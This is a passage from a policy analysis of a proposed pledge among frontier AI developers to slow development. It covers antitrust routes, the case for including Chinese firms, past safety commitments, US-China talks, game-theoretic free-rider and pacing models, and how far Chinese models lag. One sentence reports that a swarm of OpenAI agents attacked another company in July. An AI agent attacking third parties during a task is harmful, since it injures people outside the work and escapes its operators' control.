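| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions | High, possibly illegal per se |
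| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges developers to test and to pause | Largely disappears |

The shared auditor helps because each company can sign a contract with the auditor instead of with its competitors. But in practice, one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would make any private design work better, and would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

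A short list of leading companies probably increases the antitrust risk. Under the rule of reason, a court would be more concerned about a joint limit among market leaders than about one among a few small firms. Antitrust officials would have reason to object because other companies can't easily replace the leaders, which is also why the leaders would be invited first.

### Ways round it

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks (2025)* describes concern inside the labs that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny, and says that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what was permissible. In an earlier Lawfare article, published in March, Felstead argued that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, could announce that they would judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.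 The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance is the quickest remedy, but it would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

Congress could do more by creating a safe harbour, a category of agreements that the law protects in advance. Companies that share information about cyberattacks already have one. An existing law on joint research gives partial protection, but Holland & Knight doubt that it is enough for an agreement to limit the pace of development. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss such limits.

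A law requiring developers to stop or slow down at set thresholds would be cleaner than either, because obeying a law isn't conspiracy. Felstead considers this the best solution and the least likely in the near term. The law would also turn the pledge into a regulation, and Congress would have to decide which companies it covered.

In October Holland & Knight still described a new safe harbour as a possibility, so the companies had no exemption then. The White House Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it didn't give them one. Its signers can probably discuss how to audit a model without much risk, but discussing how long each should wait before training the next model would be far riskier.

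### Is it a club for incumbents?

*The American Conservative* argues that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel and leave Anthropic with fewer competitors, because new companies can't bear the burdens that large ones can. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

A pledge among five companies would put no burden on a start-up, which could carry on while they slowed down. The complaint about new entrants is a much stronger objection to regulation that covers them too. It also applies to the accord, because its signers are to write standards together that the government may later make compulsory for everyone. A company-size threshold would exempt most start-ups from those standards, and outsiders could help write them.

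Customers have more reason to worry about the pledge itself, because five companies that discuss when to release their models could easily start discussing prices. Felstead wants labs to have a way to cooperate on safety, but agrees that they should get only a narrow antitrust exemption, with conditions that prevent them from using it as a cover for collusion.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects more broadly that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it. Amodei does write that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He answers the general charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it. They don't have to trust him if the terms bind Anthropic as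 tightly as everyone else and someone independent checks compliance.

The independence of the evaluators is therefore important. The American Conservative points out that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei names as a possible evaluator, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture does, and its contract worth about $200 million a year gives it an obvious reason not to upset its client. A common fund that paid all the signers' evaluators would help reduce such conflicts of interest.

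### Enforcement

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who found Anthropic breaking its promise could report it but couldn't fine the company or stop a training run.

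This is a strong objection to a pledge that stays voluntary, and Amodei partly accepts it, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Until they do, he relies on a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread a safety practice that demands little of a company, but it seems less likely to persuade one to give up months of progress. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to set an example it pushes its rivals to build superintelligent AI sooner.

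A conditional pledge has one built-in penalty. If evaluators report that a signer has broken its promise, the others can return to full speed, and the violator loses most of what it hoped to gain. But this also ends the slowdown, so the others might prefer to overlook a small breach. The threat is most believable in a small group, where each member's conduct strongly affects the others.

### The companies left outside

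Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argue that a slowdown in America would only let its adversaries catch up. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* instead criticises an earlier essay by Amodei, from June, for repeatedly comparing AI with nuclear weapons and then proposing a coalition of democracies, even though nuclear arms control depended largely on agreements between enemies.

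Supporters of starting with the American companies have two replies. The milder one is that the leaders can safely slow down and give up part of their lead, as long as they speed up again before they lose it all. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for this to work. The signers would need to know fairly accurately how large their lead is, and to agree beforehand on what would release them from the pledge.

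mtslive gives the bolder reply in *America First*. People who warn that China will overtake the United States often also say that Chinese companies make progress by copying public American models. If Chinese companies do depend on copying, slower American progress would slow them too, and no treaty would be necessary. Even Musk's version of pacing might then hold them back, because they can't copy a model that nobody outside its developer can use. But that pacing would not slow the American companies' own research.

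## The case for including Chinese companies from the start

Amodei's plan leaves China until last, but he accepts that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China" (quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The disagreement is about timing. The case for inviting Chinese companies at the outset is that they will find it much harder to join a pledge that American companies have already written and put into effect.

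A strong competitor outside a pledge weakens it even if that competitor never takes the lead. DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Zhipu's models are probably less than a year behind the best, and an American company that worries about them will insist on mild terms and an easy way to withdraw. The signers may then slow down very little, and return to full speed as soon as a Chinese company releases an impressive model.

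Companies that write rules also tend to write them to suit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models whose parameters they keep private, so a ban on publishing the parameters of powerful models would change little for them, but DeepSeek would have to give up its usual way of distributing its models. If DeepSeek took part in the drafting, it could bargain over such a clause. If it were invited only a year later, it would have to accept its competitors' text or ask them to reopen it, and Chinese officials could easily describe the whole pledge as an attempt to keep China behind.

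The best argument for inviting Chinese companies early is that they have more reason to sign a conditional pledge before American companies slow down. If the pledge can't take effect without some Chinese signatures, a Chinese company that wants the Americans to slow down has a reason to sign. If the Americans have already slowed down without it, the company benefits without slowing down itself, and signing would only restrict it. The Americans could threaten to speed up again unless it joined, but carrying out the threat would end the slowdown they wanted.

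The argument's weak point is its assumption that Chinese companies would give something up in exchange for an American slowdown. They would presumably welcome one, if only because it would help them catch up, but they might not slow down in return.

Besides adding Chinese companies to the eligible set, the organisers would also need a separate threshold for each country. If five American and three Chinese developers are eligible and there is a single threshold of 75 per cent, six must sign, so the pledge could take effect with all five American companies and only one Chinese company. Separate thresholds could require, for example, four of the five American companies and two of the three Chinese ones.

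### Who signed the existing pledges

No company has yet had to decide whether to join a slowdown on such terms, so the evidence comes from milder pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories. Nine were American, six were from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one, Zhipu, was Chinese.

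The organisers approached Chinese companies in the lead-up to the summit, when they realised how important China's participation would be, Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He thinks the low turnout was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but he doesn't offer another reason. The invitation may have come too late, as supporters of early inclusion would expect. The companies may equally have disliked the terms, or needed an approval from Beijing that they didn't get.

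In February 2025, two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined along with the American firms NVIDIA and Magic AI, bringing the total to 20 signatories (MLex, 2025). This tripled the number of Chinese signatories from one to three, but Zhipu was still the only one of the five Chinese developers described earlier to have signed. The number of Chinese signatories can therefore rise without including the competitors whose participation matters most for a slowdown.

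No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign at all, which shows that neither being American nor being invited early guarantees that a company will sign.

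In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Singer counts 16 of the 17 as new to this kind of promise. The exception was presumably Zhipu.

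The second Chinese pledge covers AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. CAICT and 19 other organisations launched it on 4 November 2026 at a conference in Wuzhen. The founders include Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and Douyin, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) also lists Xiaomi.

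| Pledge | Organiser | American signatories | Chinese signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Seoul commitments, February 2025 | The same | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| China's AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | CAICT and an industry alliance | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| EU Code of Practice, August 2025 | European Commission | At least 7, one of them in part | 0 | Mistral and others |
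| White House Accord, September 2026 | American government | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Convention on AI agents, November 2026 | CAICT | None named | Probably all 20 | None named |

### How the promises compare

Signatories of the Seoul and Chinese pledges of 2024 both promised red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. They also promised to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up teams responsible for safety. Singer found some of the wording identical and concluded that the Chinese drafters had probably worked from the Seoul text.

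Singer presents red lines as the core of the Seoul commitments and their main difference from the Chinese ones. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to publish frameworks stating which severe risks they would consider intolerable and, in the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce the risk enough. Singer suggests that the Chinese government was trying to show its support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and may have thought red lines too restrictive.

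The Chinese text is more demanding on other points. It has fuller requirements for protecting data and critical infrastructure. It also includes a specific commitment on the safety of open-source projects, and the Chinese companies have more of these projects.

The convention on agents deals with systems already in use. Its founders promised to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, and build in a mechanism that cuts an agent off when it behaves abnormally. Users are to keep final control over important decisions. The founders also accepted oversight by industry associations and the public, a rather vague commitment. The convention is partly a plan for growth, since they also promised to make different companies' agents work together and to spread their use through industry.

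The cut-off mechanism would be of some use if a swarm of agents attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July. But it only stops a running program, and the company can go on training the program's successor. Of all these promises, only the Seoul clause on not developing a model resembles a promise to slow down. Each company sets its own threshold under that clause, and the Chinese drafters left the clause out.

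### What the signatures are worth as evidence

The clearest pattern in the table is that companies sign pledges organised by their own government or by somebody close to it. One Chinese company signed the pledge in Seoul, and 17 signed one in China seven months later. This is good evidence that Chinese developers will make safety promises.

It is much weaker evidence about inclusion. The December pledge had a Chinese organiser, a ministry's backing and no red lines, and any of these could explain the higher number. The companies also had seven more months to think about it. A good test of whether an early invitation helps would compare two similar pledges, one that Chinese companies helped to draft and one that they received in finished form. The table has no pledge of the first kind, if that means one that Chinese and American companies drafted together.

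Signing any of the pledges was also much easier than slowing down would be, so a company's signature is weak evidence that it would slow down. This applies equally to the American signatures in the table.

Singer does give one reason to think the order of events matters. In China, he writes, a public policy idea lasts longer if people can trace it to Chinese roots. The Chinese government launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI safety, in November 2023. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments two months after the domestic pledge, which fits the same pattern, though they are only two companies.

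If Singer is right, asking Chinese companies to sign a text Americans have already written is an especially poor way to recruit them. But the pattern supports parallel work within each country at least as strongly as it supports a joint negotiation.

### Beijing's reply to the slowdown proposal

China's foreign ministry responded on Monday, 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". He did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

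The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher. KPBS quotes its editorial, which called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised a Washington Post report, Global Times also suspected the Americans of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance.

The Insider also describes an article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, as a response to the slowdown proposal. Chen accused "some countries" of using national security as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology. But his article appeared in a magazine the day after Amodei's essay, so he probably wrote it before the essay was published. It is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials already believed than of how they reacted to the proposal.

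The replies fit the prediction that Beijing would treat rules written without China as containment, but they are a poor test of it. The essay also called for continued export controls, so even unsuspicious Chinese readers could conclude that Amodei wanted to keep China behind. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. Beijing might have much less to complain about if five American companies promised to slow down and asked nothing of China.

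China objected to closed groups before the essay appeared, and its objection extends beyond AI safety. The foreign ministry had already said in June that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). In November, after the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field (VOA, 2026).

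China has also launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial, reports that the organization grew from 29 members to 37. Most are developing countries, and the members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The American-led supply-chain initiative has 26 signatories. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so joining one doesn't rule out joining the other. An organiser who wanted American and Chinese companies in one pledge would still do well to find a host outside both groups.

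### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments began talking about AI safety within days of this quarrel. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the countries warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

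Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both but said only that it respected the American choice of words.

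President Trump made clear that he hadn't agreed to a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He gave the American lead as a reason not to share ("When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other") and put that lead at a year or more, longer than most of the estimates described earlier.

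In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out his goals for the next meeting, where he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days before the summit, VOA reported that the incident channel was not yet working and that the governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

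The dispute between the US and China over chips was getting worse at the same time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found a pledge of greater cooperation on AI in the Chinese statement, but no major breakthrough.

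Two further results emerged only after the talks. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent then said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement Bessent described goes further than an earlier one between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

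The Shenzhen summit produced little that would help bring about a slowdown. Neither government has announced any limit on training, and "guardrails" could mean almost anything. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead, which seems a fair reading.

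Some of the agenda would still be useful for a pledge. Companies in both countries need to agree on a test before they can promise to pause when a model fails it, and exchanging test methods is a first step. A working incident channel would also let a signer in one country ask about a suspected breach in the other.

The sequence of events doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over who should start. China entered a dialogue two weeks after denouncing Amodei's essay, and stayed in it while the United States tightened its chip export controls. As Amodei had hoped, export controls evidently don't rule out talks on safety. But Washington had invited Beijing to these talks before there were any rules to accept, as supporters of early inclusion recommend.

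### Separate pledges with matching terms

American and Chinese companies could sign separate pledges with the same limits, each under an organiser its signatories trust. This would be a compromise between one joint pledge and an American pledge that others may join later. Each pledge could take effect only when the other does, so that neither group is bound before the other.

Separate American and Chinese pledges with similar wording fit the record better than a joint pledge. Chinese companies have signed pledges organised by Chinese bodies, and the similar wording of the two 2024 pledges suggests that texts can match fairly closely without a joint negotiation. Officials in Beijing could present their pledge as Chinese policy, and Trump could say that he hadn't opened anything up. The American companies would still need a way round antitrust law.

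The same precedent shows where matching is likely to fail. The two 2024 texts agreed on testing and transparency but differed on red lines, the clause that would have restricted development most. In a slowdown, the equivalent would be a Chinese pledge with the same title and principles but no limit on training. Someone would therefore have to compare the two pledges before either took effect, including how they count compute and how they can be amended. A small committee could do this, with each organiser appointing half the members. If the committee could not say clearly whether the pledges matched, that would be a good reason not to start.

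Waiting for Chinese companies to match a commitment also takes time. The Chinese commitments came about seven months after the Seoul ones. If the American companies had slowed to three-quarters of their usual speed right after Seoul, they would have lost a little under two months of their lead by then. That may be an acceptable loss to get started. If they had stopped completely, they would have lost all seven months, which is more than some estimates of their whole lead.

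So whom to include at the start can depend on how strict the first step is. American companies could adopt a mild limit alone while people in both countries drafted a stricter one that would take effect only if Chinese companies signed it. This would give up some leverage, because Chinese companies would already be getting part of the slowdown without agreeing to anything, but it would keep the leverage that comes from the larger part.

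### Checking a promise across borders

The most serious objection to including Chinese companies at any stage is that compliance is hard to verify. The US and Chinese governments haven't solved this problem even for a simple principle. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their understanding on military AI.

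A pledge on training speed requires much closer inspection. It is hard to imagine Beijing allowing American evaluators to work inside DeepSeek, or Washington allowing Chinese ones into OpenAI. With separate pledges, each country would use its own evaluators, so neither would have to admit the other's, but each would have to trust the other's reports.

Anyone can test a released model without inside access, and DeepSeek and Zhipu make this easier than most by publishing their models' parameters. Two matching pledges could therefore limit how much more capable each new release may be, and each side could check whether the other had complied. But such a limit wouldn't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, so it would achieve little more than Musk's version of pacing.

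The difficulty of verification is not clearly a reason to start with American companies alone. Methods for American and Chinese companies to check each other's training will take years to develop, and they will be ready later if nobody starts work on them until an American pledge is in effect.

### Signing with the state in the room

Sceptics also doubt that a Chinese company can make a pledge independently of its government. Chinese companies have closer and more explicit ties to their government than Western companies do, as Singer acknowledges. The government could forbid a company to sign, or tell it to sign and then quietly break the pledge. Domestic evaluators would answer to the same government, and CAICT belongs to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry.

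Singer draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that companies have more reason to take the Chinese commitments seriously because the industry ministry backs them. Working groups in the alliance that led the commitments also made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that led to a joint industry pledge, and both became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary slowdown in China might therefore become binding sooner than one in the United States, if the Chinese government wanted it.

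If each company has the 90 per cent chance of accepting a text used earlier, five American companies would all accept it 59 per cent of the time. Adding five Chinese companies would lower this to 35 per cent if all ten decided independently. But if the Chinese companies follow Beijing's lead, they add something closer to a single decision. The figure would then be 53 per cent if Beijing had a 90 per cent chance of approving, and about 30 per cent if it had an even chance, which may be nearer the truth.

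Most of the difficulty of including Chinese companies therefore comes from their government, so inviting three is not much harder than inviting one. An organiser who writes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu without contacting the Chinese government will probably get the same reply from all three, whatever their engineers think of the terms.

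## Whether companies left out of a pledge would overtake it

If the Chinese government refuses, or if nobody asks it, a pledge will have to start without some serious competitors. Those competitors could free ride, a problem economists have studied for decades, mostly in pollution treaties. Whether they would take the lead depends on how far behind they are and how well they can advance without learning from the leaders' models.

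### Four who restrain themselves and six who don't

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements between countries that no outside authority can enforce. Companies that sign a voluntary pledge are in much the same position, and a simple model of this kind shows the difficulty they face.

Suppose each developer that restrains itself loses c and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit b. Suppose also that b is less than c, so no developer restrains itself alone. If k developers restrain themselves together, each gets kb − c. The stable group is the smallest one for which kb is greater than c.

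In an example with ten developers, each one that restrains itself gives up c = 1 and provides a benefit of b = 0.3 to every developer, including itself. Restraint isn't worthwhile for a group of three, because each member would get 0.9 and give up 1. In a group of four, each member gets 1.2 and gives up 1, a net gain of 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would no longer gain from restraint and would abandon it, leaving the one that left with nothing, so all four stay. In a group of five, each member has a net gain of 0.5, but a member that left would get 1.2 from the other four's restraint without giving up anything, so one leaves. Four developers end up restraining themselves and six free-ride.

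The six outsiders gain 1.2 each and the four members only 0.2. If all ten took part, each would gain 2, and the total would be 20 instead of 8. Raising the benefit makes the shortfall worse. With b = 0.6, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the stable group shrinks to two and the total gain is 10 out of a possible 50. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements can do little to improve matters, and he found the same with a second model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and may renegotiate.

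A pledge that takes effect only with eight signatures solves this only if each company believes the other seven would abandon the slowdown without it. If all eight sign, each gains 1.4. If one refuses and the others abandon the slowdown, it gains nothing. But the other seven would still gain 1.1 each by going ahead, and the holdout would then gain 2.1 without slowing down.

Some later models give more favorable results. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a coalition can be large, and can grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. This gives some support to starting with mild terms. Kolstad (2014) modeled countries of different sizes and found that size didn't affect their incentive to form a coalition, but that a coalition of large countries achieved more than one of small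 countries. This suggests inviting a few leading developers before many minor ones.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies a related model to AI researchers who can follow or ignore an ethical norm. The model simulates a population of 100, divided into groups of up to 20. Following the norm lowers a researcher's payoff, but if too few people in a group follow it, the whole group risks a loss. Researchers tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the simulations, cooperation was most likely to succeed in small groups, when it required little sacrifice and researchers thought failure was very risky. A slowdown among the leading companies would involve a small group, but those companies would have to give up a great deal.

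### When a free rider can take the lead

In the ten-developer example, free riders never overtake the signers. Suppose they can, and each signer loses another 0.6 by falling behind. Each member of a group of four would then lose 0.4 overall, and it would take six members to make restraint worthwhile. An outsider would gain 1.8 from those six, plus any business it took from them, so finding six willing members would be harder than finding four.

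The benefit of restraint may also disappear, because the danger from frontier AI depends mostly on the most capable model. The example instead adds up everyone's restraint as if each slowdown made the world equally safer. If the leader stops and the runner-up carries on, the frontier stops advancing only until the runner-up reaches it. After that, the leader's restraint has little effect on the danger, and b is close to zero for everyone.

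### The leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this situation for two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete stop.

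Four quantities determine what each state does:

- the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead;
- the winner's advantage (W), from 0 if the loser is no worse off to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of the system (C), measured against the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty (σ), or how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

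The combinations lead to four outcomes. Both states pause if both fear catastrophe enough. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other. Opponents of an American slowdown worry about the fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its best chance of winning.

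Their formula gives the cost of lost control above which a laggard would join the leader's pause:

C = W/0.15 × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here P is the leader's chance of winning if both states behave alike. In the model, 0.15 is both the risk of catastrophe from racing and the boost in capability a racing state gets over a paused one.

Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If both states pause or both race, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning. If it pauses and the laggard races, its chance falls to 62 per cent. Suppose also that losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses, even though it knows the laggard will race, because its expected payoff is 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. The laggard races because its expected payoff is 0.21 from racing and only 0.12 from pausing.

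The laggard would pause too if C were above about 3.6. That threshold would fall to 2.2 if the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, or to 1.6 if uncertainty doubled instead. So a leader can make a joint pause more likely by promising to share the benefits of its AI, and it would lose less by sharing them than by being overtaken.

In this example, the leader's pause also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent if both states race to under 6 per cent if only the laggard does. The risk falls because the careful leader still wins more often than not. A leader that stopped altogether couldn't count on this, since it would eventually lose to anyone who kept going.

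Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly fear losing control, and cite petitions, polls and government safety institutes as evidence. Most of this evidence is Western, but in the case where the laggard races, China's fear has to grow, because China is the laggard. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. The model gives each state a single decision, so the leader can't pause for a while and then respond to what the laggard does.

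### When a leader can afford to wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that respond to each other. Each chooses how fast to develop AI and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances more slowly. There is no risk while the best AI model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it passes that limit, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows the further the model goes beyond the limit.

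Each firm's profits rise as its own models improve and fall as its competitor's do. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when such firms would slow down without any agreement or regulator, purely to protect their profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its competitor's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. The answer depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the risk of racing on from the safety limit:

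- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not stable.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so expectations decide which one happens.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the boundaries, so both racing and pacing are possible. The leader is exactly at the safety limit, and the follower is a little behind. Measured against the leader's current profits, continuing to race is worth 0.345 to the leader. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower catches up. Slowing is worth 0.340 to the leader if the follower then keeps racing but, by the paper's formulas, 0.370 if the follower also slows.

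The follower catches up in both cases. The leader can accept that, but not a follower that keeps racing after it has drawn level. Even a follower that hasn't signed the pledge has a reason to stop racing at that point, because a disaster would end its profits too. Signers could therefore tolerate an outsider that was catching up, provided they had good reason to expect it to stop once it drew level.

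If the leader's models are already too far beyond the safety limit, it will keep racing despite the risk. Waiting would mean giving up too much growth, and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. This is worrying because many supporters of a slowdown believe safety research is already far behind.

Secret progress also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its work for six months and safety research moves at half its top speed, the firm can gain the equivalent of a three-month lead before anyone notices. When the risk is in the middle range, joint pacing may survive only if firms can't hide their progress for long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to detect hidden progress sooner, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan.

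### From two competitors to a dozen

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race among several teams that can each neglect safety to go faster. They found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, and that additional teams can make disaster more likely. Roussel and colleagues expect a similar effect in their own model, where more competitors would probably leave fewer situations in which a moratorium makes sense.

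Information about rivals can increase risk in Armstrong's model because each team decides only once. A team that learns it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to cut corners, and nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so information lets them detect and deter cheating. Embedded evaluators are therefore more useful in a pledge whose members have agreed beforehand how they will respond to a violation.

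Fudenberg and Koh prove their results for two firms with the same top speed and the same exposure to disaster. With a dozen developers, the frontier still depends only on whoever is ahead, so developers that can't reach it hardly affect the result. But the leader now needs every follower that can catch up to slow down once it has. A single follower that thinks the risk is small, or has little profit to lose, can restart the race. A start-up with few customers fits that description, and so might a company whose government would fund it to continue.

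However, the assumption of equal top speeds probably overstates how fast Chinese followers could go, because they have much less computing power than the American leaders. The two-firm result is therefore a reasonable guide to Anthropic and OpenAI, a rougher one to American and Chinese developers as two blocs, and a poor one to all twelve companies at once.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Epoch AI's general index, which the 12-month test used earlier, is the broadest measure of the lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or eight points on the index. The highest-scoring open-weight model in its table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which also outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so the lag of open-weight models was a fair measure of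 China's lag at the time. The gap between countries looks wider over a longer period. An Epoch page that gmays shared in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives an average of seven months since 2023.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

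Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, has newer figures. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills.

| Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
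| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 months |
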